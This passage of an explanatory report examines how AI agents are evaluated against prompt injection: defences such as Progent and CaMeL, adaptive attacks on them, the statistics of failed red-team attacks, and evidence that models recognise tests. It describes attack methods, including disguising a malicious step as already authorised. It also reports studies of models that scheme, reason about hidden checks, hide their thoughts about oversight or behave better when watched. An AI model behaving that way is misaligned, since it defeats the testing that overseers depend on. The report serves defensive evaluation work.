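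That creates an opening for attackers, because the result may contain a planted instruction. Progent closes it with a solver, a program that can determine whether a logical statement is true for all possible values. The solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If not, Progent applies them automatically. If so, the change is an expansion, and somebody has to approve it. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink:

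allowed(P₀) ⊇ allowed(P₁) ⊇ allowed(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if a planted instruction completely deceives the model that writes the rules.

Progent guarantees that an agent can't gain new permissions without approval, but not that the initial rules are right or that the approver will refuse a bad request. The guarantee also holds only if the user is honest. Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product, or attacks that only change the agent's written answer.

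On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. This was a hard test of the whole system, but it also disabled the part the proof covers, since an approver who always agrees permits any expansion. The 1.0% is therefore a measurement against a fixed set of attacks, like those in the previous section, and the proof does not guarantee that result. The initial rules, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed all the rules and expansions, no attack succeeded.

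### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, also controls where data may go. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but never the retrieved text, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts facts from it. It has no access to tools.
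3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and calls the tools. It labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, policies check the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allow or refuse the call.

For the office agent, the plan might be to fetch the unread mail, have the second model list the people who asked for the schedule, and send it to each of them. The stranger's email can't add a search for the customer list, because the planning model never reads the email. The stranger might still trick the second model into listing his address, but the address would carry a label showing it came from an outsider's email, and a policy could block sending anything there.

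According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers found that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL processed nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent. The threat model excludes only two successes that the benchmark recorded, both described in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). In one, the user told the agent to follow a document, and the document directed a payment. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text search counted that as an attack.

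*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports reruns of CaMeL that show how much the defence depends on its policies. With the policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. Turning the checks on stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. In two runs without the checks, even the separation of the two models failed. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file contained.

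### What the guarantees assume

The labels have to be right. If the employee copies a paragraph from the stranger's email into her request, CaMeL treats the paragraph as hers, because it trusts the user's input. Narisetty and colleagues think that none of the systems they surveyed specifies well enough how labels are assigned. Wrong labels can let attacks succeed. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) tests a monitor that hides dangerous tools from the agent until it has authorisation. Planted instructions never succeeded while the authorisation records were genuine. When attackers could forge the records, the success rate rose to 25%, the same as for a simpler method without this check.

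Labels can also get lost between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a system in which one agent assigns work to others and CaMeL protects each agent separately. A few attacks succeeded, all because text from a web page went into the first agent's instructions to the second, and the second agent trusted it as an instruction. Each copy of CaMeL had followed its rules. When the researchers sent such text through a separate channel that kept its label, they saw no successful attacks.

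The policies also have to be right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Many rules are also hard to express. CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, so they have no natural way to require an agent that opens a security ticket to eventually resolve or escalate it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs, which can enforce such a rule but sometimes rejects safe plans.

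If a colleague's genuine request and an impostor's request look identical to an office agent, any rule must treat them alike, so the agent will either refuse the colleague or obey the impostor. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) states this as a theorem, but the theorem is conditional. The title overstates the result, because the theorem doesn't prove that such pairs exist in every workplace, and a trusted way to check the sender's identity would remove the ambiguity in this example.

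Another gap is side channels, which leak information through the way a program behaves even when every explicit transfer of data obeys the rules. An outsider might learn something private from whether an agent sent a permitted message or stopped with an error. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python, the language in which CaMeL's plans are written, prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

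Finally, every tool call has to pass through the monitor. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program between an existing agent and its tools, so a company doesn't have to change the agent. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy can't protect tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools bypass it. A buyer who reads only that a product "uses Progent" would not know whether this limitation affects the office agent.

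### An adaptive test of Progent

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested, but they did not test designs that fix the agent's plan in advance. Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in external monitors rests largely on tests with fixed attack sets, the same kind of evidence that had made those 12 defences look strong. In June 2026 they reported an adaptive attack on Progent. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its security tools on this type of defence, and their results have not been peer-reviewed.

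Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that also wrote Progent's rules. They combined eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments with all the malicious tasks. The standard attack was a stock template. The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the rules, which is the only part of Progent that an attacker's text can influence. It presented the malicious action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised, so that the model would expand the rules to allow it. The table shows averages over three runs.

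| Environment | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did not raise the average. This fits the theory that a fixed rule is harder to beat than a detector. Shi and colleagues had also attacked Progent adaptively, using GPT-4o, with similarly low success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

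The experiment can't show whether the defence was strong or the attack weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instruction made it less forceful, so the agent itself was less likely to follow it. They could have checked by trying the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, but their three conditions did not include this. If the attack had succeeded in, say, 10% of cases there, most of the apparent resistance would have come from the wording of the attack.

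The agent ignored the planted instructions in the office workspace even without Progent, so that environment adds nothing to the comparison. Without it, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. Results varied little between runs, but repeating the same attack shows only that its result is stable.

Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model. Some of the security may therefore have come from the agent completing fewer tasks.

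Narisetty and colleagues left two stronger attacks for later, one that uses the model's gradients and one that reaches its goal through permitted calls alone. The second would be especially informative, because Progent doesn't claim to stop it. Results for one configuration of Progent also may not apply to another. Narisetty and colleagues let the rules expand during a task, whereas *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a later comparison of defences under adaptive attack, runs Progent with updates switched off.

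### What is left to attack

A sound design argument changes what testers should do. If the office agent's monitor really refuses every attachment to an outside address, it is a waste of time to send the agent thousands of reworded emails in the hope that one attachment gets out. The argument already covers the wordings. What it takes for granted is still open to attack, and each assumption suggests a test:

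| Assumption | How it could fail | A test for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor sees every call | A built-in tool bypasses it | Have the agent use each tool once and look for the call in the monitor's log |
| Labels show the true source | The user pastes in a stranger's text, or another agent passes it on | Send harmless marked text by every route and read its label on arrival |
| The rules allow only what the task needs | A gap, or a harmful combination of permitted calls | Try to get the customer list out with permitted calls only |
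| The approver refuses bad requests | Habit or haste | Slip a dangerous request in among normal ones |
| Permitted behaviour reveals nothing | Errors, timing or a missing message | Change a secret and see whether an outsider can notice |

Some of these tests are much more conclusive than attacks on a model. A fixed rule produces the same result for the same call every time, so one attempt can settle a question that might remain uncertain after hundreds of attempts on a model. Testers can also work through the whole list of tools, which they can't do with every possible email. Tests of permitted calls and side channels remain open-ended, because testers have to think of a combination of calls or a leak before they can try it.

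The guarantee is also weaker when its assumptions are more likely to fail. If an attack can succeed only when at least one assumption fails, its chance of success is at most the sum of their chances of failing. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of finding a wrong label and a 2% chance of finding a gap in the rules, and the only other assumption that might fail is that the approver will reject dangerous requests. In Anthropic's study, testers rejected a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. If the approver did no better, the limit would be 1% + 2% + 86%, or 89%, and the proof would offer hardly any protection. If the company automatically refused all expansions, the limit would fall to 3%, but the agent could no longer finish the to-do list that a colleague sent by email.

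## What does a failed attack show?

If a tester fails to get the customer list past the office agent's filter, either the filter is good or the tester is not skilled enough. A failed attack is a null result, much like the company's 10,000 clean sessions, and its value as evidence depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the agent was unsafe.

Kaur measures this value with two probabilities. She writes q₁ for the chance that an attack procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ for the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), which she converts to bits:

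evidence per trial = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

Each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. The last column of the table assumes even odds before the attack.

| q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Bits | Chance that the system is unsafe after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

All three procedures beat 90% of unsafe systems, so their attack success rates look equally impressive, but they differ in how often they beat safe ones. A team might often beat safe systems because its scoring counts harmless replies as successes, or because it has so much computing power that it breaks systems no realistic attacker could. A failed attack can still be informative when q₀ is high, as long as q₁ is higher still. If q₁ is 0.99 and q₀ is 0.9, a failure provides 3.3 bits, because a safe system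 resists ten times as often as an unsafe one.

A good attack team can provide the same evidence as a list of prompts with far fewer tests. Kaur considers a campaign with a 0.9 chance of breaking an unsafe agent and a 0.1 chance of breaking an acceptable one. If the unsafe agent fails on 0.1% of benchmark prompts and the acceptable one on half as many, one failed campaign is equivalent to about 4,400 clean prompts. If the company wants the odds that the office agent is safe to rise a hundredfold before trusting it with the customer list, three failed campaigns are enough.

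The campaigns have to be independent, though. An expert who sends a hundred emails, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires somebody else to start without the first expert's notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her formula by counting every email as a trial, which would raise the result from 3.17 bits to 317.

### Could the team have succeeded?

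A team that fails can't learn q₁ from its failure. Kaur's solution is a positive control, a system with a known weakness that the team attacks in the same way. For the office agent, the control could be the same agent with its filter switched off, or an old version with a documented hole. If the team can't break the control either, failing against the current version means very little. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

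By this standard, the fixed template provided zero bits of information about the defences added to GPT-5 Mini, because it never worked on that model even without them. The adaptive attack on Progent provided an unknown number of bits, because Narisetty and colleagues did not try it on the undefended agent.

A control also needs enough runs. If the team breaks the weak agent in nine campaigns out of ten, the 95% interval for q₁ is about 55% to nearly 100%. If q₁ is 55% and q₀ is still 0.1, a failed attack provides one bit of evidence, instead of the roughly three bits it would provide if q₁ were 90%.

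Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the test report published with the model in July 2026, gives attack results with and without safeguards, which provides a usable control. Professional attackers planted instructions in 129 simulated web environments, with ten attempts at each. In this test, auto mode combined the classifier with a filter on incoming content, and no attack succeeded when it was on. Without these safeguards, attacks worked in 11 environments when the model used extended reasoning.

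Only those 11 environments tested auto mode, because the model resisted the attacks in the other 118 on its own. Assuming the same attacks would have worked again in those 11, auto mode stopped all of them, but at the 95% confidence level it could still miss up to 24% of such attacks. Attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 worked in 81 environments without the safeguards and in one with them, which puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 6%. The Opus 4.8 test therefore supports a stronger claim about auto mode, even though attacks still worked in one environment. Both limits apply to attacks like these, and an attack designed specifically to get past auto mode may succeed more often.

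### One attempt or a hundred

A report that an attack failed should also include the number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 and since superseded, Anthropic published results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark used attacks from Gray Swan's first public contest that had worked on several models. Gray Swan measured how often at least one attack succeeded within a given number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rate as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for 10 and 63% for 100.

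As in CAISI's tests, success rises more slowly than it would if all targets were equally easy and attempts were independent. A simple model with two groups of targets fits well:

| Attempts | Measured | Every target falls 4.7% of the time | 63% of targets fall 7.5% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The fit doesn't prove that 37% of the targets are immune. If each attempt on those targets had a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, the overall success rate after 100 attempts would be 65%, which is hard to distinguish from the 63% expected if they were immune. After 1,000 attempts, it would be 78% rather than 63%. A test with 100 attempts therefore can't support a claim about an attacker who makes 1,000.

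The attacks were also written in advance, so the measured curve leaves out what an attacker learns during the attack. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, learning accounted for all the successes on three scenarios. Anthropic expects that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses will do better than its figures.

Anthropic no longer reports this benchmark because its recent models score too well on it to be told apart. The replacement uses 1,130 attacks from a newer contest with 28 scenarios.

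| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

These numbers aren't comparable with the Opus 4.5 series because the attacks and scenarios are different. Treating them as a fall from 33.6% to 2.0% would greatly exaggerate the improvement if the new attacks were weaker against Claude.

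Rates per attempt can hide how failures are distributed. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts per scenario. With extended reasoning and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding and 0.54% in tasks where the model uses a graphical interface. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while the graphical-interface successes all came from one of 14. If all scenarios had been equally vulnerable, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 27 of the coding scenarios and 9 of the graphical-interface ones. A developer could reduce the graphical-interface rate to zero by fixing the one weak scenario, but the coding failures suggest a more general weakness.

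Few developers publish enough data for such comparisons. VentureBeat compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic broke down its prompt injection results by number of attempts.

### How good were the attackers?

The human contest run by Nasr and colleagues gives a rough scale of attacker quality. On the same scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human contestants collectively succeeded in all. Since every scenario was breakable, 69% is an estimate of q₁ for the search. If the search never succeeds against a secure system, one failed search provides 1.7 bits of evidence and divides the odds of a weakness by about three, which is useful but far from proof.

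A company that hires two of the contestants can't assume that they would find everything the whole group found.

Humans don't always have the advantage, either. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing with each other. The paper reports that this model substantially outperformed human attackers on data from the second Gray Swan contest, but cautions that this does not mean it is better than humans everywhere. A company should therefore measure q₁ for the team it uses instead of assuming a value for "experts" or "automated tools".

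Different attackers also find different weaknesses. When Jain and colleagues pooled the successful attacks of three models, they had up to 2.4 times as many unique attacks as the best single model found. If the office agent withstands one attacking model, it may still be vulnerable to more than half of the attacks the three would find together.

A null result can also become outdated. In November 2025, Shade failed in every attack on Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning in computer-use tasks, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no safeguards. Anthropic took this as a reason to build stronger attacks. For Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200 on a graphical interface, also without safeguards. These figures don't show whether the newer model was weaker or the attacker stronger.

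### Thousands of attacks, a handful of tricks

Developers sometimes cite the number of attacks they have tried or collected, but that number can grow without the test covering anything new. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from training, where developers use successful attacks to teach a model to resist.

They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and with two training methods, one that rewards good behaviour and one that teaches the model to imitate recorded examples. The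 table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks broke.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but only the first difference is big, and the others are one or two tasks. As Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out, the test tasks were also known weak spots, because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment is good evidence that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that bigger collections are usually worse.

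He and colleagues suspect that both programs kept reusing a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. To check, they had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, then reduced these descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. Another model rated how well the list explained attacks from an unseen family, with scores converted to a scale of 0 to 1. If a program kept finding relevant strategies, its score should have risen throughout the run. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two rounds.

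Both programs had incentives to vary their attacks, but these measured differences in wording rather than strategy. RL-Hammer could earn credit for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When He and colleagues rewarded an attacker for new strategies instead, its score reached about 0.60. They have not compared the model's ratings with human judgement, and they don't claim that repetition explains the whole difference between the defences.

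Other work supports the explanation. *AutoPI* (2026) cites an experiment in which the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after developers added attacks based on only two templates to a model's training. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) attributes the narrowing to rewards that depend only on success. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so the rewards favoured repetition. Updating the defender during training delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it.

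Repeating similar attacks weakens a null result, just as clustered sessions weaken a clean record. Suppose a vendor reports 7,000 failed attacks on the office agent, but the attacks are 700 versions each of only ten tricks, with a correlation of 0.5 between versions. With the correction used earlier for groups of similar tests, they count as about 20 independent attacks. *AutoPI* proposes reporting how many categories of technique produced at least one success. For a null result, the equivalent would be a list of the techniques tried. Such lists are hard to compare, however, because each research group uses its own categories.

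### When the judge is wrong

Many attack tests rely on a language model or a simple program to decide whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how its errors change the result. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

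In one example, two systems each fail 50% of the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the first system appears to fail 46% of the time and the second 60%, because the judge makes different errors on them. On the first, it detects 76% of real failures and wrongly reports a failure in 16% of the other cases. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%. A buyer would prefer the first system, although neither is safer.

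Judges do behave differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues mention Claude 2.1, an old model with a particular way of responding safely that two common kinds of judge often marked as harmful. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. A tester who knows these errors can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

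When no attack appears to succeed, the main worry is that the judge missed some successes. If it recognises only about half of them, as the OpenAgentSafety judge did, the upper bound on the success rate doubles. For one browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a model that sometimes raised false alarms but missed almost nothing. False alarms are the better kind of error when the aim is to trust a result of zero successes.

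False alarms distort results more when the test counts whether any of many attempts succeeded. If a judge wrongly marks one failed attempt in 1,000 as a success, then with 200 independent attempts per scenario it would report a success in 18% of scenarios against a perfectly secure agent. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to make sure that none had exploited the scoring. This protects against false successes, but finding missed successes requires someone to read the attempts marked as failures too.

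### Do two success rates measure the same thing?

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method made 392 attempts at each harmful request, and its developers used the most promising response. The second generated one response per request. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison can't show which method is better. The researchers liken it to comparing survival after two years on one drug with survival after three years on another.

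They also tested repetition without any jailbreak. They drew 50 responses to each plain request from the old model Llama 2 7B, at a setting that makes its answers highly random, and obtained a success rate of 83%. In an earlier study with a slightly different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

The attacker's goals have to be comparable too. The same earlier study used 160 supposedly forbidden requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at its ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. We learn little about safety from a high success rate on such requests.

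Attack success rates for a single model can differ widely for similar reasons. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, but in 4.7% of single attempts on the older Gray Swan benchmark. The contest's rate includes every contestant's failed experiments, while the benchmark used only attacks that had already worked on several models. Both rates are accurate, but a vendor could report only the one that looks better.

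The table for Opus 5 needs similar care, because Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. Anthropic also warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because contestants had developed some of the attacks against that model.

An overall rate also hides the opposite weaknesses that Jain and colleagues found in different models. The rankings of the three models agreed only weakly across the 21 scenarios, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. A company choosing a model for the office agent should therefore look first at the scenarios that involve email and customer files, even if another model has a better average.

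## Does an agent behave the same when it is tested?

The attack results so far apply to real use only if an agent treats a test attack as it would treat a real one. Suppose a tester builds a fake version of the office agent's mailbox, in which every message has the same date and every contact works for "Example Corp", and plants an instruction to send out the customer list. The agent might recognise the test and refuse, but follow the same instruction in a similar email from a real stranger.

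The possibility that an agent behaves differently when tested is the best argument for relying on ordinary traffic. Employees send the agent genuine requests, so nothing in them suggests a test, and its responses are by definition how it behaves in use. The strength of this argument depends on how often models recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and on whether they then behave differently.

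### How often models recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a joint study of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Part of the study followed o3, now an old OpenAI model, through a stage of training that rewarded success at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. The researchers tested the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Over this stage, the share of runs in which its written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, according to a March 2026 post by OpenAI. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. The model's awareness of alignment tests grew even though this training included none.

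The same post describes a broader habit called metagaming, or reasoning about grading or oversight that the task doesn't mention. For example, a model given an impossible coding task may reason about whether hidden checks will run on its answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured both habits in GPT-5.2. It also measured whether a separate copy of the model, given a whole transcript, would classify it as a test.

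| Source of the transcripts | Copy classified it as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays of real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

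The copy almost always recognised a test when the researchers asked, mainly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. But it mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of runs while taking the tests for scheming, so a model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily think about it during the test.

A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of its thinking. In one test, which gives a model a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between the late stage of o3's training and its release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI could not yet tell which.

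Newer models show more awareness of being tested. Anthropic noted "concerning hints" of it in Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, and in June reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found this awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

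Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a different measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored above the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no idea of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which a reader would need to know to correct the audit's results.

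### When recognition changes the result

A simple model shows what the correction would need. Let s be the share of attacks in which the agent suspects a test, and f its failure rate, which may differ depending on whether it suspects one. If suspicion is the only relevant difference between the test and real use, then

real failure rate − measured failure rate = (s in tests − s in real attacks) × (f without suspicion − f with suspicion)

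Suppose the office agent suspects a test in 80% of test attacks and 10% of real ones, and obeys 2% of planted instructions when suspicious and 10% otherwise. Its failure rate will be 3.6% in the test but 9.2% in real attacks. The two rates would be equal if the agent suspected a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion did not change how often it obeyed.

Several experiments suggest that agents sometimes behave differently when they think they are being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presents a joint study with Apollo in which researchers edited the models' written reasoning. The models withheld or distorted relevant information more often when the researchers removed thoughts about a test, and less often when they added such thoughts. This is evidence that awareness of a test affects behaviour, rather than merely being correlated with it.

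In the same study, training o3 to avoid scheming cut its rate of hidden misconduct on tests from 13% to 0.4%. In conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, such training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two rates differently, so they are not directly comparable. The training also made the models more aware of being tested, and OpenAI names such awareness as one possible reason for the smaller improvement.

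One sentence telling a recent model that its task is a test may be enough to change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the start of a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the line was the most telling of several changes from an earlier experiment.

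Anthropic instead intervened inside the model, suppressing internal signs of awareness of being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes its finding that this modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. One reading is that the model will be less safe in real use than in tests. Anthropic also offers another reading, that checking for a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case a real attacker would trigger the same check, the first bracket would be close to zero, and the test would be accurate.

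This second reading matters for prompt injection, because a stranger's email telling the agent to send out the customer list looks odd whether a tester or a criminal wrote it. If that oddness makes the agent cautious, it will be cautious in a real attack too. Cues mislead a tester only if a real attack would lack them, as with the identical dates in the imitation mailbox.

### When tests look worse than real use

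An agent can behave worse in tests than in real use, though people usually worry about the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings they meet during a task, and compared the results with similar decisions in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

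The likely explanation is that models often misjudged what the test was for. Those that correctly inferred they should respect the warning succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought the test was about resisting prompt injection. The latter presumably mistook a genuine warning for an attacker's text. The office agent could make the same mistake with a note in a file asking it not to send the contents outside the company.

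Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts. Stating only that the agent was in a test made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered it. The line peralice used may have worked because it mentioned behaviour, which hints at the objective. The comparison with Codex is less certain than this experiment, because the real cases only roughly match the test cases and six models are a small sample.

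An agent's belief about whether it is monitored can also affect its behaviour when nobody is testing it. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models, several of them old, had to choose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when a cue suggested that somebody might monitor their answers, with average gaps of about 5 to 50 points. The researchers worded the rules differently for each value, so wording may explain some of the variation. Still, the result is a problem for the argument from ordinary traffic, since an agent that behaves well because it expects someone to read the logs may behave differently when it thinks nobody will.

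### Lessons from malware analysis

Security analysts have long studied programs that behave differently under observation. To find out what a suspicious program does, they run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage real systems. Some malicious programs check for signs of a sandbox. If they find any, they crash, wait or imitate harmless software, and attack only when they reach a real victim. As analysts make their sandboxes more realistic, malware authors keep finding subtler signs to check for.

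In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should prepare for AI agents that act differently under test, as some malware does. They don't claim that agents are malware or need a hidden goal to act this way, since ordinary training could produce the same result. An agent's tools give it many ways to notice a test, such as seeing files left by the test software, measuring how quickly tools respond or checking whether a website exists.

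They recommend that testers first list what an agent can observe and what it might gain by appearing safe. Testers should then run the same tasks in several set-ups that differ in tool software, logging and response times, and report the worst result. If the office agent leaks the customer list only when its mailbox has a realistic history, an average over all the set-ups would partly hide the weakness.

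Testers should be careful when reporting the worst result, because results also vary by chance. If an agent fails 10% of the time in each of five set-ups and testers run each one 20 times, the worst of the five will have an observed failure rate of about 18% on average. Testers should therefore run the worst set-up again before concluding that the agent recognised the others as tests.

Aonzo and colleagues also suggest treating an agent's repeated checks of its surroundings as a warning sign, and repeating attack tests at unpredictable times after release. They argue from experience with malware, and acknowledge that studies of agents have shown parts of the risk only under controlled conditions. The most direct precedent is a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to misbehave when the prompt stated a particular year. The hidden behaviour persisted after standard safety training.

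### Tests built from past conversations

A tester can avoid many artificial cues by starting from real conversations, as OpenAI's replay method does. It cuts off each conversation after a user's message and has a new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds.

GPT-5.2 showed about as little test awareness in replays as in real use (see the table above). The audit would also have found calculator hacking, the browser-tool misuse described earlier, before the release of GPT-5.1, which introduced it. However, OpenAI established that the audit would have found it only after the release, and only for this one fairly common behaviour.

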